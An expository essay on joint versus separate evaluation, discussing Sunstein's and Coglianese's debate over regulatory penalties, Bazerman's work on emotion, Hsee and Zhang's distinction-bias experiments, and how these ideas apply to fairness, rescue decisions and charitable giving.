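Comparison can also mislead by leaving out relevant cases. Sunstein and colleagues extended their argument to the fines that American agencies can impose. A serious violation of worker safety rules carried a civil penalty of up to $7,000, while illegally importing exotic wild birds carried a penalty of up to $25,000. They doubted that the public would support this pattern.

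In *Bounded Evaluation* (2002), Coglianese looked more closely at the same two laws. Their maximum penalties depend on the violator's state of mind, and the researchers had compared an unintentional violation of one law with a knowing violation of the other.

| Maximum civil penalty | Violator did not know or intend | Violator knew |
|---|---|---|
| Worker safety (serious violation) | $7,000 | $70,000 |
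| Importing wild birds | $500 | $25,000 |

In each column the penalty for endangering workers is higher. The match isn't perfect, since the $25,000 maximum also covers anyone in the business of importing birds, who ought to know the rules. Employers also face costs that bird importers don't. Injured workers can claim compensation and sometimes sue, and a regulator can have a dangerous workplace closed. Coglianese cites an estimate that American employers paid about $25 million a year in federal safety penalties, compared with more than $20 billion in premiums for workers' compensation insurance and $70 billion in extra wages for risky jobs.

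He finds the same thing in parking fines. New York City charged $180 for parking in a space reserved for disabled people and $55 for blocking a fire hydrant, although blocking a hydrant could lead to deaths. But firefighters can break into a car and move it, which a disabled driver can't do. Fines may also need to be higher where inspectors are less likely to catch the offender.

Coglianese argues that people who see two policies side by side tend to compare them on one dimension, usually the importance of what each protects, just as people who see one policy tend to think about one category. Their judgment that the policies are incoherent can therefore be as narrow as the separate judgments they are criticising. He distinguishes comparative coherence, whether policies fit with one another, from instrumental coherence, whether a policy achieves its own aim. Checking comparative coherence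 requires some knowledge of many policies, whereas you can check instrumental coherence only if you know one policy in detail. Someone with limited time has to choose between them, and two figures on a page don't give enough information to check either.

Sunstein and colleagues reply that legislators rarely weigh such factors, and that the existing penalties are implausible as the result of careful thought about all of them. They point out that the laws protecting African elephants and American eagles carry the same penalty, though there is no obvious reason for the chance of detection or the other remedies to be the same. Sunstein and colleagues are probably right about how the penalties came about. Coglianese himself notes that when Congress raised worker safety penalties in 1990, the record contained no comparison with other agencies. But legislators can set a sensible penalty for poor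 reasons. The choice between JE and SE depends on whether a person who compares $7,000 with $25,000 can tell that something is wrong, and in this case the people who compared them overlooked the violator's state of mind.

### Comparing cases to manage emotion

Max Bazerman, a Harvard business professor who helped to discover JE/SE reversals, has a different reason for recommending comparison. In *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*, Bazerman, Gino and colleagues (2011) argue that moral problems often provoke an emotional response and, with it, an intuitive verdict. Emotions can inform a judgment, but they can also lead to ethical failures that people would avoid by thinking more deliberately and analytically. People are more likely to rely on emotion when they consider one option at a time, so showing them two or more at once should help.

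In 2014 Kaplan objected that this falsely splits the mind into an emotional half and a reasoning half, since people both feel emotion and reason whether or not they are comparing. In *Reply: The power of the cognition/emotion distinction for morality*, Bazerman and colleagues agreed and said they had claimed only a difference of degree.

A difference of degree would be enough for the recommendation Bazerman and colleagues make, provided that emotional judgments are also worse than deliberate ones in the cases that matter. Sometimes they clearly are, as when donors feel more for one identified victim than for a whole group. In other cases the emotion responds to something real. Disgust at a cruel act may be how a person notices that cruelty matters, and Kelman's worry about blunted feelings applies to a technique for managing them. Someone who defends emotion in moral judgment can accept everything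 Bazerman and colleagues say about psychology and still prefer the verdict from separate evaluation.

In *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions*, Bazerman (2016) makes a more cautious claim, that comparison leads to decisions that fit better with a person's long-term preferences. If so, comparison would lead someone with bad long-term preferences to act on them more reliably. Barak-Corren and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the 2011 team, also suggested after their trolley experiment that comparing cases may polarise moral judgment.

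### Why Sunstein came to trust neither mode

By 2018 Sunstein, now writing alone, had stopped treating the judgment people make in joint evaluation as the one that counts. He rejects the view that joint evaluation is more reliable because it gives people more information, and he identifies a typical failure in each mode. In separate evaluation, people may neglect a characteristic that matters because they can't evaluate it without a comparison. In joint evaluation, because the difference between the options is so easy to see, people may give too much weight to a characteristic that hardly matters. Which options are paired can also distort their judgment.

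The economics blog Marginal Revolution, explaining Sunstein's point that full information doesn't guarantee full rationality, suggests that the music dictionary with 20,000 entries may be worse for most purposes than the one with 10,000, since it is heavier and finding a word takes longer. Most writers on the experiment assume that more entries are better. If the blog is right, students in JE responded to a number that was easy to compare but mostly irrelevant, while those in SE paid attention to the torn cover, which they would see every time they used the book.

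But in some cases joint evaluation is plainly right. One package of baseball cards contains ten valuable cards, and another contains ten valuable cards plus three less valuable ones. Sunstein reports that inexperienced traders offered more for the ten-card package when they saw only one package, but more for the thirteen-card package when they saw both. Three extra cards don't make a package worse, so separate evaluation produced the mistake. Experienced traders showed the same reversal, but less sharply, presumably because they could compare a package with others they remembered.

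Anyone who controls the presentation can exploit either weakness. A seller whose customers see only one product will show them a good feature they can judge, such as an intact cover, and describe a poor one with a figure that means nothing to them, such as total harmonic distortion of 0.01%. A seller whose customers compare products will point them to a difference that looks important, whether or not it will affect their lives. Lawyers could do much the same. A lawyer whose client would look better beside a worse offender will want the jury to hear about one, and the opposing lawyer will want the case judged alone or beside a trivial one.

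Sunstein concludes that the better mode depends on the purpose of the judgment. For hiring without discrimination, joint evaluation has the advantage. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) found that people who evaluate candidates jointly focus more on individual performance and less on group stereotypes. For the buyer's welfare, the answer depends on whether the feature that stands out in the comparison will matter to her afterwards, and Hsee and Zhang study how often it doesn't in their work on distinction bias.

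Deterrence is a harder case because both modes may fail to serve it. On the economic theory of punishment, a penalty should be higher when the wrongdoer is less likely to be caught. In experiments Sunstein describes, people set the same punitive awards whether the chance of detection was high or low, and a strong majority rejected varying penalties this way. Seeing a second case could make people's outrage more consistent, but they would not consider the chance of detection unless someone persuaded them that it mattered.

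Sunstein thinks JE is often better for law and policy in general, but that SE may stop some features of a case from getting too much weight. He would prefer a third mode, global evaluation, in which people judge an option against the full range of relevant options instead of one or two. This would remove the main weakness of JE, because nobody could skew the result by picking the second case. Sunstein says global evaluation would be much better under the right circumstances but is often not feasible.

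In their 2002 article, Sunstein and colleagues explain why it would be so hard to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve. They open with a remark by Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, on why the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines didn't rationalise the whole system. Breyer said it couldn't, and he invited anyone who doubted this to write such a ranking and compare it with their friends' lists. Sunstein and colleagues agree that ranking different kinds of wrong is too complex for ordinary people, and that different social groups may rank the categories differently. They also raise a worse possibility, that people have no consistent moral intuitions to uncover, because they construct their preferences as they go along and depend heavily on the immediate context. In that case people who saw every crime at once would still produce a ranking, but it might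 be different the next day.

Approximations are more practical. The students who rated Jane's exam score needed only the worst and best scores to judge it sensibly, and a court could give jurors a similar scale showing the usual range of awards across many kinds of case. The 2002 article discusses a grid of penalties that an agency would draw up by comparing cases in advance. Either way, someone has to build the scale, and any bias in it would affect every case instead of one.

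Sunstein's position changed less between 2002 and 2018 than the titles suggest. In 2002 he and his colleagues already opposed simply showing comparison cases to juries, because a small selection would be arbitrary and easy to manipulate, and they denied that a wider view is always better. But they used the verdicts people reach when comparing cases to show that isolated judgments were faulty, and they described the effect of comparing different kinds of harm as "an improvement in the quality of judgment". In 2018 Sunstein treats those comparative verdicts as judgments that may also be wrong, so a reversal no longer counts against separate evaluation in particular.

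Sunstein's *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023) repeats the 2018 conclusions almost word for word. *The outrage heuristic* restates his older claim that people produce patterns of punishment they would reject if they saw them, and does not return to the question of which mode is better. But it adds that a justice system built on outrage will make serious and systematic errors from a utilitarian point of view. Even if outraged verdicts were more coherent, they would still ignore the chance of getting caught.

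## Does comparison exaggerate differences that hardly matter?

By 2018 Sunstein believed that people who compare options may give too much weight to a difference that hardly matters. A reversal between joint and separate judgments can't show whether he was right, because it doesn't reveal which group made the mistake. Hsee and Zhang found a way to detect errors in joint evaluation. They asked people who were comparing several outcomes to predict how happy each would make them, then checked the predictions against the ratings of people who experienced only one.

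Hsee and Zhang distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A JE/SE reversal is an internal inconsistency, because people's preferences change even though nothing important about the options does. A substantive inconsistency is a failure to choose what is best for oneself. They think substantive inconsistency matters more, and that comparing options often causes it. The underlying error is distinction bias, in which people comparing options overpredict how much a difference will matter to someone who meets only one of them.

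### Two curves

Hsee and Zhang open with the example of a woman choosing between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. She compares the two salaries while deciding, but once she starts work, she lives on one and seldom thinks about the other. Hsee and Zhang expect her to overestimate how much happier the extra $10,000 will make her, but not how much the tedium will bother her, so she may take the wrong job.

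They claim only that people compare more when choosing than when living with the result. A homeowner still sometimes thinks about the neighbours' house, and a buyer who views a single house compares it with the one she lives in now. *Consuming experience*, by Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues, supports the claim with five experiments. People expect to be happier with the best of several mediocre things than with the worst of several excellent ones, and the experiments suggest that they overestimate how much such comparisons will matter.

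Hsee and Zhang draw curves for how people rate different values of an attribute, such as salary. In joint evaluation (JE), the curve is steep and smooth, because people who see several values can tell them apart. In separate evaluation (SE), it is close to a step. People who see one value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad, so their ratings jump at a reference point and barely change on either side. The reference point may be zero or whatever level the person treats as neutral. The SE curve is even flatter when people judge by feeling, because they are less sensitive to size than people who calculate, according to *When Is More Better?*.

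Hsee and Zhang compare the slopes of the two curves. For two values x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is the better one, their comparison amounts to this:

overprediction = [J(x₂) − J(x₁)] − [S(x₂) − S(x₁)]

The J bracket is the difference people predict while comparing, and the S bracket is the difference between the ratings of people who each saw only one value. A positive result means comparison exaggerated the difference, and a negative result means comparison understated it.

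Suppose that J(x) = x, while S(x) is +1 for every value above zero and −1 for every value below. Going from 2 to 4 raises J by 2 and leaves S unchanged, so people who compare the values overpredict the difference by 2. Going from −1 to 1 raises both by 2, so their prediction is accurate. Going from −0.5 to 0.5 raises J by only 1 but S by 2, so they underpredict the difference. Hsee and Zhang suspected that underprediction could happen when two values lie on opposite sides of the reference point but close together relative to the other values shown, though they thought it less common than overprediction.

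They call a difference quantitative if both values lie on the same side of the reference point and qualitative if they lie on opposite sides. Distinction bias should affect only quantitative differences. A difference between two numbers can still be qualitative, such as the difference between losing and making money on a stock. For an investor who knows that the average return was 11% and uses that as the reference point, the difference between 2% and 20% is also qualitative.

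The theory makes a firm prediction only if the researcher knows the reference point in advance. For most people, job offers of $60,000 and $70,000 differ only in amount, but for someone who earns $65,000, one is a pay cut and the other a rise. Hsee and Zhang add that people may have several reference points for one attribute. If an expected bias didn't appear, a defender of the theory could always explain its absence by supposing that a reference point lay between the two values. Their experiments mostly avoid this problem by using cases where the reference point is obvious.

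### A book of poems

In Hsee and Zhang's first experiment, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group read four scenarios, in which nobody, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought the book. The researchers encouraged this group to compare the scenarios and asked how they would feel in each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each read one scenario and answered the same question.

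| Copies sold | Seen together (J) | Seen alone (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies to 240 raises the rating by 5.20 points in joint evaluation (JE) and 0.72 in separate evaluation (SE), an overprediction of 4.48 on a scale that spans eight points. The three SE groups who had sold some books were about equally happy, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Going from no copies to 80 raises the rating by 1.68 points in JE and 4.96 in SE, so comparison understated the difference between selling nothing and selling something by 3.28 points.

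Both errors come mainly from one rating. The JE students' ratings of the best and worst scenarios were within 0.7 points of the SE students' ratings. But the JE students rated selling 80 copies 3.34, in the unhappy half of the scale, while students who saw only that scenario rated it 7.14. Selling 80 copies looks like a success until people compare it with selling 240. Comparison seems to have moved the reference point as well as sharpened the differences, although Hsee and Zhang's two curves share one reference point.

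An obvious weakness of the experiment is that nobody sold any books. Both columns record imagined feelings, so the data show that JE and SE give different results but not that SE predicts real happiness better. Students in JE may also have spread their answers across the scale to show which scenarios were better, rather than to forecast how they would feel in each. Or, as Hsee and Zhang acknowledge, they may have been predicting how they would feel about 80 sales if they knew that 240 had been possible.

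A second version of the study replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book (A, B, C or D), and the JE and SE curves almost coincided. Students already know exactly how good a B is, so they learn nothing new from seeing an A beside it. This is evidence against the idea that people in JE always spread their answers out, because they could have done so with grades but gave ratings close to those of people who saw only one grade. Hsee and Zhang believe that attributes as familiar as grades are the exception, but they don't test how common such attributes are. People with long experience of a field may know many of its attributes this well.

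### Real words and a mixed replication

Hsee and Zhang ran a test with real experiences, using 360 students and four lists of words: 25 negative words (such as "hatred" and "loss"), 10 negative words, 10 positive words (such as "love" and "win") and 25 positive words. One group compared all four lists and predicted how they would feel after reading each. Four other groups each read one list and then rated their feelings on the same scale from 1 to 9.

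| List | Predicted while comparing | Felt after reading one list |
|---|---|---|
| 25 negative words | 3.33 | 4.64 |
| 10 negative words | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| 10 positive words | 6.03 | 6.69 |
| 25 positive words | 6.73 | 6.27 |

Students who compared the lists expected 25 negative words to be worse than 10, and 25 positive words to be better than 10. The readers felt no such difference. The students who compared overestimated the difference by 0.69 points for the negative lists and 1.12 for the positive ones. But they were almost exactly right about the step from 10 negative words to 10 positive words, predicting a difference of 2.03 points when the felt difference was 2.07.

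The people making predictions hadn't read any lists, which could have explained their errors. Hsee and Zhang therefore added four groups who heard about only one list and predicted how reading it would feel. These groups' predictions resembled the readers' reports, not the predictions of the group that compared lists. The errors therefore didn't come from imagining the task instead of doing it, at least with a task this simple.

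Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated both experiments with 824 participants from Mechanical Turk. The poem-book result replicated, with people in JE again overpredicting the differences between 80, 160 and 240 sales but not the difference between none and 80. The word-list result did not replicate, as people in JE did not consistently overpredict how much the length of a list would matter. Anvari and colleagues conclude that the support for distinction bias is mixed.

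The failure is hard to interpret because participants in the replication copied and pasted the words, whereas the original students read them. Copying is a chore, and 25 words take longer than 10, so even someone comparing two lists of pleasant words might not have preferred the longer one. This could have hidden a real bias. The original result could also have been a fluke, since the effects were small and each group had only about 40 students.

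The evidence that held up in replication comes from studies in which participants did not experience the options. The replication therefore gives good reason to think that comparing options makes people predict larger differences between them, but much less reason to think that people who encounter only one option will feel what the separate-evaluation ratings suggest.

### The larger chocolate

A wrong prediction does no harm unless someone acts on it. Hsee and Zhang's third experiment, which Anvari and colleagues did not repeat, tested whether distinction bias leads people to choose what they will enjoy less. The 243 participants were students at a university on the east coast of China. They had two options:

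- Write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram Dove chocolate.
- Write about a success in their lives while eating a 5-gram Dove chocolate.

The tasks differ qualitatively, since remembering a success is pleasant and remembering a failure is not, while the chocolates differ only in size. Nobody could save the chocolate for later.

One group compared the options, chose one for themselves and then did it. Another group chose for other students and was told to make them as happy as possible. Hsee and Zhang told this group that the other students would never know the alternative existed, which removes the ambiguity in the poem-book study. Two further groups had no choice and received one option each.

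In both groups of choosers, 65% chose to write about a failure and get the larger chocolate. Among students given no choice, those who wrote about a success were much happier than those who wrote about a failure (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to +4).

The choosers also rated the tasks and the chocolates individually. This table compares the predictions of those who chose for others with the feelings of those who had no choice.

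| | Predicted for others | Felt by others |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| Writing about a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Eating 15 grams | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Eating 5 grams | 0.47 | 1.94 |

The choosers expected the larger chocolate to add 2.20 points of happiness, but it added nothing. They expected the pleasant task to beat the unpleasant one by 2.71 points, but the actual difference was 4.52. They underestimated this difference mostly because they didn't realise how bad it would feel to write about a failure.

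The students who chose for themselves made a similar but smaller error. They expected the larger chocolate to be better by 1.29 points, but those who ate it were only 0.64 points happier with their chocolate, a difference that could be due to chance. Hsee and Zhang suggest that these students were not in pure separate evaluation when they ate, because they had seen both chocolates. Those who chose to write about a success were happier overall (2.61 against 0.09). The students who had no choice provide cleaner evidence, because the choosers sorted themselves into the two groups and those with a recent success to write about may have been happier anyway.

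### Other explanations for the choice

Hsee and Zhang consider several other reasons why most people might have chosen the worse option. One is that the choosers hadn't yet eaten or written anything, so they may have known less than the people who had. But students given only one option predicted their overall happiness just before they began, and their predictions already favoured the success (2.52 against −0.65). These students had no more experience than the choosers, and differed in having only one option to think about.

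Another possibility is that a large majority slightly preferred the bigger chocolate while a minority strongly preferred the pleasant task. Most people would then choose the chocolate, and average happiness would still be higher with the pleasant task, without anyone making a mistake. Hsee and Zhang see no reason to think that preferences were distributed this way. They add that this distribution wouldn't explain why people overrated the chocolates and not the tasks.

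The most serious rival explanation is that people knew which option would be more pleasant but chose the other for a different reason. Hsee and his colleagues had already described a habit they call lay rationalism, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever looks like a rational consideration, such as quantity. In one of their studies, most people would choose a large chocolate in the shape of a cockroach over a small one in the shape of a heart, yet most said they would enjoy the small one more. To test whether lay rationalism explained their own result, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more people which option would make other students happier. Two-thirds named the failure with the larger chocolate. If their answers are typical, people chose that option because they expected it to be more enjoyable.

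This check is weaker evidence than Hsee and Zhang suggest. With 33 people, a two-to-one split could be luck, and they ran it only for people choosing on others' behalf. The predictions of people who chose for themselves also don't quite fit their choices. Their average ratings add up to 1.35 for the failure and the larger chocolate, and 3.19 for the success and the smaller one. Adding two ratings is a crude way to estimate overall happiness, and averages can hide a lot. But if people had chosen by adding up these predictions, most would probably have picked the success. Distinction bias made the chocolate look more important than it was, and something else, perhaps lay rationalism, probably also led people to choose it.

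Hsee and Zhang found the same pattern in a study that paired a picture of an ugly adult with a 72-decibel noise, and a picture of a cute baby with a 78-decibel noise. People choosing between the two preferred the quieter option, but among people who experienced only one, those who got the baby were happier. A difference of six decibels is easy to hear when someone plays the noises one after the other, but a person who hears only one has little idea whether it is loud.

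### Salaries and houses

If distinction bias operates outside the laboratory, it might help explain why money seems to matter so much when people choose and so little when they report how happy they are. Hsee and Zhang start from three findings of the time: nearly everyone prefers more money to less, average happiness had not risen as successive generations became richer, and richer people were only slightly happier than poorer people at any given time.

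Their explanation is that someone choosing between incomes is in joint evaluation (JE), so more money looks clearly better. Someone reporting how happy she is thinks mainly about her own life, and except at very low incomes she is on the flat part of S. She sometimes compares herself with a neighbour who has a new Jaguar, which would produce a small link between wealth and happiness within one society. Comparing herself with her parents' generation won't make her happier than they were, since they could compare themselves with their own parents.

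The economist van Praag reached a similar view from survey data. He found that people's evaluations generally rise more steeply with income when they judge a range of imaginary incomes than when they judge the incomes they have. Hsee and Zhang also cite work by Frey and Stutzer, who found that people with longer commutes are less satisfied with their lives even though they have larger homes or higher pay.

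These patterns fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because other explanations predict them too. People may adapt to a higher income, or want more as they earn more. Hsee and Zhang propose distinction bias as an addition to these explanations. Only experiments that hold adaptation fixed, as the chocolate study roughly does, can show that comparison has a separate effect. *General Evaluability Theory* later gave a broader account of when people mispredict how strongly they or others will respond to a difference. It also offers an explanation of duration neglect, the tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted when judging how good or bad it was.

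### Matching the mode to the use

Hsee and Zhang illustrate the practical problem with a man shopping for expensive loudspeakers. One pair looked good with his furniture, and the other was ugly but sounded very slightly better when he compared them in a soundproof room. He bought the ugly pair, soon couldn't stand the sight of them, and moved them to the basement. At home he had no other pair to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day.

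Hsee and Zhang describe three ways the shop could have asked for the buyer's opinion. The salesperson could let him switch between the speakers with a remote control and ask which he enjoys more. She could keep both pairs in one room but ask him to study one at a time and write down his impression of each. Or she could put them in different rooms, have him write down his impression of one pair, and give him a tea break before he hears the other. Hsee and Zhang suspect that the separate rooms would lead to the best choice and the remote control to the worst, though they don't test this. With separate rooms, the buyer would still have to compare at the end, but he would be comparing his impressions of living with each pair rather than their sounds.

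This advice contradicts the usual recommendation, which experts on decision making also give, to put the options side by side. But Hsee and Zhang's rule is that people should choose in the mode in which they, or whoever receives the option, will experience it, so they do not recommend SE in every case. A woman buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will compare hers with others. If she judges a dress on its own, she may be less happy at the party.

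The rule applies only when the purpose of the choice is a good experience. A college admissions officer who wants the students with the greatest academic potential should compare all the applicants, because JE is more likely than SE to identify them. Hsee and Zhang assert this without testing it, but hiring research by Bohnet and colleagues supports something close to it, since JE was also the more profitable way to choose people for a job. In such choices, a small difference that comparison exposes may be what the evaluator needs to know, even if nobody would notice it in daily life.

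Distinction bias can also affect people who choose for others. A policymaker compares several policies, but her constituents live under one. Lawyers choose for clients, and in some families parents choose whom their children marry. Economists usually explain bad choices in such cases by a difference in tastes or interests between the chooser and the person she acts for. Hsee and Zhang's results suggest that a well-meaning chooser with the same tastes could still choose badly, because she has seen the alternatives and the other person hasn't.

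Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler argued in 1986 that consumers who judge whether a company has acted fairly rarely compare the event with others, whereas theorists who study fairness compare one scenario with another. In their view, the theorists therefore concentrate on factors that stand out in a comparison but have little influence on what consumers think is fair. That is a mistake if the theorists want to predict how consumers will react, but it may not be if they want to know what is fair.

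## Is experience the right yardstick for a moral judgment?

Hsee and Zhang can call a comparative judgment mistaken because they can check it against what people actually experience. The students who expected more happiness from a larger chocolate were wrong, since the people who ate it felt no better than those who ate a smaller one. Moral judgments rarely allow such a check, because someone who says that an injury is worse than a fraud isn't predicting how anyone will feel.

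Hsee and Zhang themselves write that in the earlier experiments on JE/SE reversals, nobody in joint evaluation (JE) had to predict how people in separate evaluation (SE) would feel, so the JE answers were different but not biased. Hsee and Zhang's argument counts against comparing moral cases only if the judgment is about how somebody will feel, that person will meet only one of the options, and the SE rating comes from that person or from someone who would feel the same.

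Whether experience is the right yardstick depends on what the judge is trying to do. She may be predicting how someone will fare, as when a hospital manager asks which way of breaking bad news will distress patients less. She may be ranking outcomes or wrongs, as when a government divides money between rescue services. Or she may be deciding whether to thank someone, forgive him or be angry at him for what he did. A company that pollutes a river can raise all of these questions at once, and the mode of evaluation that works best for one may work poorly for another.

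### Predicting how people will fare

The argument from experience applies directly here, and one of the best tests of it concerns fairness. *When fairness matters less than we expect* (Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson, 2016) reports seven studies in which allocators used a fair or an unfair procedure to decide which of two receivers would get more money. The allocators consistently overestimated how much the fairness of the procedure would affect the receivers' happiness. In the last two studies, the average receiver was happier with more money from an unfair procedure than with less money from a fair one, the opposite of what allocators predicted.

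The explanation resembles distinction bias, but it depends on timing. Before the money changes hands, the difference between a fair and an unfair procedure is easy to see. Afterwards, the receiver has a sum of money and the procedure is over. When allocators and receivers swapped these points of view, allocators stopped making the mistake and receivers started making it. Because the swap changed when people looked at the allocation, the studies are consistent with distinction bias but don't isolate the effect of seeing two options instead of one.

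Cooney and colleagues claim that the allocator's position leads her to overestimate how much receivers care about fairness, however much they do care. She may therefore give up too much efficiency to make the allocation fair (the "price of fairness"). In their discussion section, which Bownds (2016) reprinted on his blog, they deny that receivers care little about fairness, and they expect its importance to vary with what is at stake.

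But the price is too high only if a fair procedure is meant to make receivers happy. Cooney and colleagues note that allocators and receivers can agree completely about which procedures are fair and still differ in how much fairness matters to them at the time. A receiver can be pleased with her larger share and still think she got it unfairly. *When fairness matters less than we expect* therefore shows that allocators misjudged receivers' feelings, but not whether they were wrong to want a fair procedure.

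*A matter of principle or a matter of money* also finds a difference between fairness and satisfaction. In its online experiment, 334 participants rated the two separately. The ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so either one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Some participants could be satisfied with getting more tokens and still not call it fair.

The remark about theorists and consumers that Hsee and Zhang cite comes from a telephone survey in Toronto that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) describe in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*. In one version, a factory sells tables for $150 each. Respondents were asked whether fairness requires it to change its price if it finds materials that cost $20 less per table, and if it instead saves the $20 by inventing a more efficient way of making tables. Some respondents heard these questions in the opposite order,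 and some heard about a carpenter, a wholesaler or a furniture shop instead.

The researchers expected people to let a firm keep more of a saving that came from its own efficiency. When they compared the first answers of different groups, they found no sign of this. If anything, slightly more people let the firm keep its old price when the saving came from cheaper materials. But each person had answered about both kinds of saving, and comparing the two answers gave a different result. Two-thirds named the same fair price both times. Among the rest, 62% named a lower price when the saving came from cheaper materials, as the researchers had predicted (p < .001).

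Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler call a rule of fairness weak if it affects people's judgments only when they compare contrasting cases, and strong if it does so without a comparison. For example, people will object to a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels in a blizzard even if they haven't heard about a shop that didn't. A theorist works by contrasting cases, so she will notice many weak rules, find some of them obvious, and overestimate their influence on the public. The researchers advise measuring a rule's strength by showing the contrasting cases to different people.

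This is good advice for predicting which firms will anger their customers, but it does not show that weak rules are mistaken. The researchers themselves say a weak rule may be valid, and they give the example of two prizes, a week in Paris and a week in Paris plus one dollar. People who rated the prizes separately would surely find them equally attractive, yet anyone choosing between them would take the extra dollar. A firm that fears a boycott can ignore a distinction its customers notice only when someone points it out, but a regulator judging whether the firm acted fairly needs a better reason to ignore it.

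### Eighty people and a hundred and sixty

Suppose one rescue plan will save 80 people from a flood and another will save 160. Someone who hears about only one of the plans will be delighted, and probably about as delighted by either. The students in Hsee and Zhang's study, similarly, expected to be about as happy with 80 buyers for their poems as with 160. But 80 more people live under the second plan, so a defender of SE would be wrong to conclude that the gap between 80 and 160 is another difference that looks large in comparison and hardly matters.

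The two cases differ in whose experience the ratings measure. The poet's own happiness was at stake, and the poet rated it. The person who hears about the flood is a bystander, and her delight is a very small part of what the rescue achieves. If rescue benefits each person equally, a plan that saves twice as many people does twice as much good. Being rescued instead of left behind is also a qualitative difference for each person in the water, the kind that people feel strongly without any comparison. So even someone who thinks that only experience matters should prefer the plan that saves 160, as long as she counts the experiences of the people in the flood.

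The Paris example shows the same thing. People who rated two rescues separately could hardly tell one that saved 80 people from one that saved 81, even though the eighty-first person has as much at stake as any of the others.

Research on insensitivity to numbers suggests that this mistake is common. In the study by Desvousges and colleagues of birds dying in oil ponds, people offered about the same amount however many birds were at risk. That is 4 cents per bird to save 2,000 birds and about 0.04 cents per bird to save 200,000. Taken as estimates of what the birds are worth, the offers imply that a bird loses about 99% of its value when many more birds are in danger, which hardly anyone believes. The offers make more sense as a measure of how people feel about dying birds, since a donor who pictures one bird covered in oil may feel much the same whatever the number. With human victims, people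 can even rank the options the wrong way, as they did in Kogut and Ritov's study, where one identified victim ranked above a group.

Limited budgets partly excuse the people who priced the birds. If $80 is a fair offer for 2,000 birds, a proportional offer for 200,000 would be $8,000, which few households could afford. That explains why the offers did not rise a hundredfold, but not why they rose by only a tenth, unless $80 was already the most that people could spare for any number of birds.

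Comparison should at least put such outcomes in the right order, but it won't necessarily give each one the right weight. On a scale from 1 to 9, someone could rate rescues of 80, 160 and 240 people at 3, 6 and 9, and would then have no room for a rescue of 2,400. Multiplying by the number of people saved works better than either joint or separate evaluation, and someone who does this can judge a single rescue without comparing it to another. The advantage of joint evaluation is that it reminds people that the number matters, which they tend to forget when they judge by feeling.

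The flat SE curve is relevant to ranking outcomes when the quantity is how much each person gets, not how many people get it. Suppose a government can give $4,000 each to 1,000 people or $2,000 each to 2,000 people. In a similar example, Hsee and Zhang predict that people will overestimate the difference in happiness between winning $2,000 and winning $4,000 in a casino. If either payment raises the recipient's happiness by one unit, the larger payments produce 1,000 units in total and the smaller ones 2,000. An official who compares the two amounts may therefore overrate the larger payment, which would be distinction bias in a moral decision.

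A recipient may feel equally pleased with either sum on the day she receives it, even though the extra $2,000 would have cleared a debt and spared her a year of worry. Happiness ratings would have to cover that year to show that the smaller payments do more good.

### Two charities and three points

Comparison can distort a ranking of outcomes too. Imagine a donor using a website that scores charities out of 100 for how well they manage their money. One charity scores 94 and pays for university scholarships. The other scores 91 and trains midwives in a region with few hospitals. If she saw either charity alone, she would take its score to mean it was well run and think mostly about its work. When she sees both, the three-point gap stands out because the score is the only feature measured on the same scale for both. She has no such scale for comparing a scholarship with a trained midwife.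 She may give to the charity with 94 points because that choice is easy to explain, even if she would agree on reflection that the midwives matter more.

The donor makes the same kind of mistake as the loudspeaker buyer, but the loss falls on women who give birth without help. The buyer found out he was wrong once he had to look at the ugly speakers every day. The donor will probably never find out, because she won't meet the students or the midwives and may feel equally good about either gift.

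Medium maximization, which is Hsee and Zhang's term for pursuing something like points while neglecting what they are for, could make this worse. In one experiment they describe, people could do a short task for 60 points or a long one for 100. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, with 60 getting vanilla and 100 getting the same amount of pistachio. Most people chose the long task, although most preferred vanilla. Hsee and Zhang treat this as a separate error from distinction bias, but a charity's score can encourage both, because it matters only as a sign of what a donation will achieve.

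In the experiment on charity overheads, comparing two charities helped donors because it made the number of lives saved easier to judge. In the invented case, comparing hurts because it makes a minor figure easier to judge. Showing the donor one charity at a time would remove the distraction, but she would have no way to tell whether her money could do more elsewhere. She would be better off seeing both, with a note explaining how little a three-point difference matters.

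### Responding to what one person did

A person whose friend has broken a promise needs to decide how to respond to him, and she can do that without ranking the broken promise against other wrongs. The promise, her anger and his apology all happen once, in one friendship, so separate evaluation seems the natural mode.

Judging a case on its own can also work well, because people often find a standard inside the case. In later surveys, Kahneman and colleagues described a photocopying shop that pays its one employee $9 an hour. After a local factory closes and unemployment rises, other shops hire reliable workers at $7, and the owner cuts the employee's wage to match. Of the people asked, 83% thought this somewhat or very unfair. In another case, a landlord raises the rent to cover his higher costs, so a tenant on a fixed income will have to move, and 75% called this completely fair or acceptable.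 The researchers explain that people judge a firm against a reference transaction, the terms that the two sides are used to, such as the old $9 wage. A firm may pass on higher costs to protect its usual profit, but it may not exploit a stronger market position to worsen the other side's terms.

Neither verdict matches how badly the other person fares. The tenant has to leave home, while the worker loses $2 an hour and keeps the job. Someone might well choose to help the tenant first and could still agree that the shop owner behaved worse. Comparing the two cases is useful for deciding whom to help, but it might mislead someone judging whether the landlord deserves blame, because it makes the size of the tenant's loss stand out.

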